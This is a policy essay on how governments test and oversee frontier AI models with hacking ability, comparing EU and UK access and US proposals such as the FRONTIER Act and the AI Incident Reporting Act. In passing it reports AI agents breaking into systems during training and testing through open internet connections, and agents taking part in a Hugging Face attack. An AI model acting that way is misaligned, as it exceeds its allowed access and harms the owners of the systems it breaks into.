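Astra is a fairer test, since OpenAI released it a month after the powers took effect. Britain's AISI had access before the release and ENISA within a week after it, so AISI's lead was much smaller than with Mythos. OpenAI's offer in May probably explains ENISA's quick access at least as well as the Act does.

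Neither ENISA nor AISI got access to Mythos 5.1 in September. For that model, a restriction on users outside the United States mattered more than Britain's expertise or the EU's law.

However, the AI Office has obtained documents from developers under the Act. It can demand an account of how a company protects its models and fine the company for a false answer, whereas AISI has to rely on what developers agree to share. Most of the documents are confidential, so the public can't tell how useful they are.

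### Who would test a model for the AI Office

To evaluate a model under Article 92, the AI Office needs people who can tell real hacking ability from a lucky run. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser to support its model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before August, also advises the office. These advisers could help it choose a test and interpret the result, but AISI's Zero Energy took months of full-time work to build.

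The office plans to have others do some of that work. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including one contract to evaluate the safety and security of AI agents. ENISA could also help, because its staff are already testing models from three developers for hacking ability.

On 27 November the AI Office asked experts for proposals on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Such an evaluator could watch agents during training and testing, when the summer's break-ins happened. The evaluator might have noticed the open internet connections before an agent used them.

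An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for a year may also become reluctant to embarrass them. The AI Office has asked whether individual evaluators should rotate and have to wait before taking a job with the developer. It has also asked who should judge their qualifications, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact their reports. A developer has a good reason to remove a working exploit from a published report, but could give the same reason for removing an embarrassing failure. The office has suggested, as one safeguard, that the report state what is missing and whether the omission affects its conclusions. It will discuss the proposals at an online workshop in January 2027.

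## Proposals for who should test, who should decide and who should answer for it

American critics of the present arrangement disagree about how to change it. Some would keep the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 but have outsiders check it or make its rules public. Several members of Congress want auditors, incident reports and a legal power to stop a dangerous model, and one wants government testing before any high-risk release. Others would leave release decisions to the companies. None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026.

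### Outside assessors for the NSA's test

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark rewarded a model for finding flaws but gave no credit for chaining them into an attack, nobody outside the process could see the mistake, and the director would go on applying a faulty test. Liu slightly overstates the director's power, because the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries also help to build the benchmark, though they too are inside the process.

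Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run for the government, to check the work. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities, so a classified test could stay classified. Their agreements with the government also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

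Liu's plan follows the model of FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud services. An outside assessor tests a cloud company's security, and officials read the results and decide whether to authorise the service. Cleared federal agencies would likewise keep the final decision under Liu's plan. They could overrule an assessor, but only by disagreeing with someone who had examined the evidence.

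Liu accepts that this would take time and money. The centres could check the benchmark just once for each new version, but assessing every model as well would use up some of the 30 days that the order allows, which officials had already cut from 90.

The best objection is that the assessors' funding could compromise their independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that these centres depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors them. That relationship is supposed to help them give objective advice. But the Pentagon would be choosing the centres that check the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and a centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. Liu treats the centres' existing ties with the agencies as an advantage, and those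 ties would speed up the work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of the same kind at the Commerce Department, which could recruit from the same pool as industry. This would make the assessors somewhat more separate from the NSA, but Commerce would have to set up the centre first.

Liu's other recommendation, which would be easier to carry out, is that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional water utility could then see whether it qualified, and a security firm that officials rejected could cite the criteria in response. NIST could do this without waiting for the assessors.

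### Published thresholds and the encryption precedent

De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release. She proposes judging any such review by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions:

1. What makes a model covered? She wants officials to publish the relevant kinds of capability and the standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict a review before it finishes training.
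2. How long can the review last? There should be a maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why.
3. Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do about a wrong decision? It should get written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority.
5. What will the public learn? At a minimum, officials should publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

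Her precedent for the first answer is the key lengths in the encryption export rules. A key length suits a published rule well because it is a fixed property of the product, two inspectors will get the same number, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try.

Hacking ability is much harder to put in a rule. Suppose the rule covered any model that took over UK AISI's simulated company network in at least five of ten attempts. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would reach that threshold in about half of such tests. If the threshold were 50 of 100 attempts, it would do so in less than a fifth of them, and the government could afford the extra attempts at a few hundred dollars each. But even with more attempts, the rule would have to specify which tools the model gets and how much text it may produce in each attempt, since both affect the score.

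Training compute is easier to count. De Mooy notes that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. She treats such a figure as only a screen, because developers can stay just under it, better algorithms do more with the same computing power, and a little extra training can greatly change what a model does. She proposes a public screen, based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. A developer would learn from the screen only that officials want to test its model, but that is most of what it needs to know to plan a release.

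Her second answer is harder to put into practice. If testers found on the last day that a model could break into well-defended networks, it would be released by default unless a law let officials prevent it. The export-control order against Anthropic showed that existing law is poorly suited to this, so a fair time limit depends on Congress passing a new law.

### What Congress has in front of it

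Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, two days after Trump signed the executive order. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called the order's voluntary review an important step but argued for a national framework in law. A House Democratic commission on AI found the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

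The draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its authors split it into 11 bills, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports. None had reached the House floor by 17 September. Other members introduced bills of their own. These are the ones that bear most on dual-use cyber capabilities:

| Bill | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
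| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed private verifiers for the largest developers; an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary | Introduced 23 July; in committee, with a rewrite under way |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Developers report incidents and dangerous capabilities to Commerce within seven days | Introduced 25 June; in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced 23 July; in committee |
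| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Gives CAISI a basis in statute | House Science Committee approved it in June |
| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | Better tracking of AI security and safety incidents | Senator Warner introduced it on 21 July |

Any of these bills that have not passed when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it is unclear what kind of AI law the party will pursue.

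### Private verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private bodies called independent verification organisations. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain one of these organisations.

The verifier would examine how the company manages catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available. The company would pass if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk.

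Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that the science moves too fast for Congress to write one testing method into law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed. OpenAI also supports compulsory outside audits, but CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that it has not endorsed the whole bill.

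The weakness is that verifiers would compete for developers' business and could win it by being lenient. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and requires Congress's audit office to report yearly on the verifiers' independence. But it protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless one would mainly risk losing its licence. To apply the pass mark, a private firm would also have to weigh new medicines against the chance of a billion-dollar attack. An elected government should make that judgement, or at least set the terms for it.

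### An emergency power with limits

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only its developer is using it. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait. The order must state its basis, the conditions for lifting it and any corrective action that would help. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must share the evidence and bears the burden of proof. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.

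These rules would have changed how Anthropic was treated in June, when it got 90 minutes and no description of the threat. Members of Congress had to write to the department for an explanation, whereas under the bill four congressional committees would receive a copy of any order within three days.

The bill would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. A provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, while the real one lasted 18 days. No court could have reviewed the provisional order in that time unless Anthropic raised a constitutional claim or the department made the order final.

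The technical requirements are also weaker than they look. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if he has already published methods that bear on the question, so he can avoid this duty by publishing none. He must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule her, and the section doesn't require him to consult the NSA or CISA.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not rule out another export-control order like the one in June, because Lutnick gave a different ground for that order, the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future Secretary could do the same, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Officials could also still make informal requests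 like the one to OpenAI, because the bill makes improper restrictions unenforceable and a request is already unenforceable.

Fathom complains that the government could step in only once a catastrophe was imminent. On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She would also keep stricter state laws, which the original bill would have overridden. The full text of the revisions had not appeared by late November.

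The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The revenue threshold could leave a new model uncovered during the months when officials know least about it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

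### A duty to report

Moran's other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is the most developed version of the mandatory reporting that Trump's task force is considering. Developers of models that the Commerce Secretary designates would have to report an incident within seven days of knowing, or having reason to believe, that it had happened. Near-misses would count if only luck prevented harm, for instance because a stranger happened to reject malicious code. Developers would also have to report a model that could materially help with attacks on important software or infrastructure. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to tell Commerce about Astra's hacking ability whether or not it took part in the voluntary review.

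To counter lawyers' advice to write as little as possible, the bill bars the use of reports as evidence against the developer that filed them. Governments could not use them to regulate the company either, though they could act on them to prevent harm. This is a serious drawback, because an official who learned from a report that a company's testing was careless would need independent evidence before penalising it. I think the drawback is worth accepting for incidents that outsiders would otherwise never hear about.

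The bill also does not require anyone to tell the victim. In the Medicare case, Commerce would have heard from OpenAI within a week of the discovery, but Australia would have depended on American officials to pass on the news. The Secretary must inform certain congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if the danger is continuing, but the bill's list omits the chairs of the homeland security committees, which oversee CISA.

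### Money and a statute for CAISI

All of these schemes need people who can test a model. The June draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. CAISI would also receive fees from verifiers and large developers, and could pay experts above the normal federal scale. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill the House Science Committee approved authorises $20 million a year through 2032, and that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he would support more. Congress would still have to appropriate the money and could provide less than the authorised amount.

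The committee passed the bill by 29 votes to none, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026), so a statutory basis for CAISI is probably the least controversial proposal. But Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts for its work, according to the House Science Committee Republicans. Under the June draft, the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director. Such a statute would make CAISI harder to abolish but would give its director little protection from the White House.

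### Approval before release

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, comes closest to proposing mandatory approval. Under her National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework, AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Broadband Breakfast mentions no pass mark for the tests, so it is unclear whether a bad result alone would block a release.

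The case for requiring approval is that a voluntary review is least effective for the developers who most need it, because a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part. The people its model harms also never agreed to take the risk. A compulsory test would protect careful developers too, since a rival couldn't gain weeks on them by skipping it. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that developers probably won't do enough unless the government steps in.

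The strongest argument against an approval office is that governments can't yet test models well enough to decide. AISI, with roughly eight times CAISI's budget, spent five months on a network that it expected no model released in 2026 to solve, and two models solved it before the year ended. An approval office would have to keep replacing its tests at that pace for every major developer. If it fell behind, it would either delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones, and customers would take its approval as proof of safety.

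Requiring approval would also give officials a powerful way to punish companies they dislike. A federal judge has already found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and votes in Congress on individual companies would encourage more retaliation. Requiring companies to submit models for testing, but not to win approval, would avoid much of that danger and still prevent them from opting out of testing.

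### Leaving release to the companies

The opposite view is that agencies should take briefings, warn operators and help fix flaws, but leave release decisions to the companies. The White House endorsed part of this view in July, when one of its officials said that release decisions belonged to the companies, but its conduct over GPT-5.6 was inconsistent with that statement.

The technology industry's campaign has focused on state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure rests on the association's own assumptions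 and does not measure the cost of testing models before release.

The better argument for staying out is that delay also hurts defenders. While officials hold back a model, a hospital's security team can't use it, and attackers may soon be able to download something similar. Officials could help more by getting patches written and installed. The June draft has provisions for this, including CISA grants to maintainers of critical open-source software and a requirement that large developers give them access to their models for security work.

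These measures deserve support regardless of who decides on releases. But they don't remove the objection that a developer profits from an early release while others bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Defenders may also need the weeks a limited release gives them, as Microsoft did with Mythos Preview.

### What the camps disagree about

The proposals differ less over secrecy than the arguments over the August framework suggest. Liu would leave the benchmark classified, and De Mooy would classify specific technical findings. They disagree with the White House about keeping the rules, the criteria for partners and the results of a review secret. To defend that secrecy, an official would have to explain how an attacker could exploit such information, for example the fact that a review took 30 days. The FRONTIER Act takes a middle position and would make final emergency orders public, but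 not provisional ones.

The dispute over intelligence agencies is harder to settle, because every alternative judge has interests too. The NSA wants to use the models it assesses. Commerce promotes the American AI industry, and private verifiers would need developers as clients. Homeland Security has fewer conflicts, but CISA has lost over a third of its staff. Liu's proposal has an advantage because it doesn't depend on a neutral agency. If a second group of experts ran the same test and got a different result, the NSA would have to explain the difference, whatever its motives.

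The camps differ most over what happens when a developer refuses a review. De Mooy suggests encouraging participation by letting companies advertise that a model has completed the review. That might attract a developer with a safe model, but it would do little to persuade one that expected a bad result. Supporters of the voluntary scheme can cite OpenAI's cooperation in June, but it came less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so it is poor evidence of what a developer would do if refusal carried no threat.
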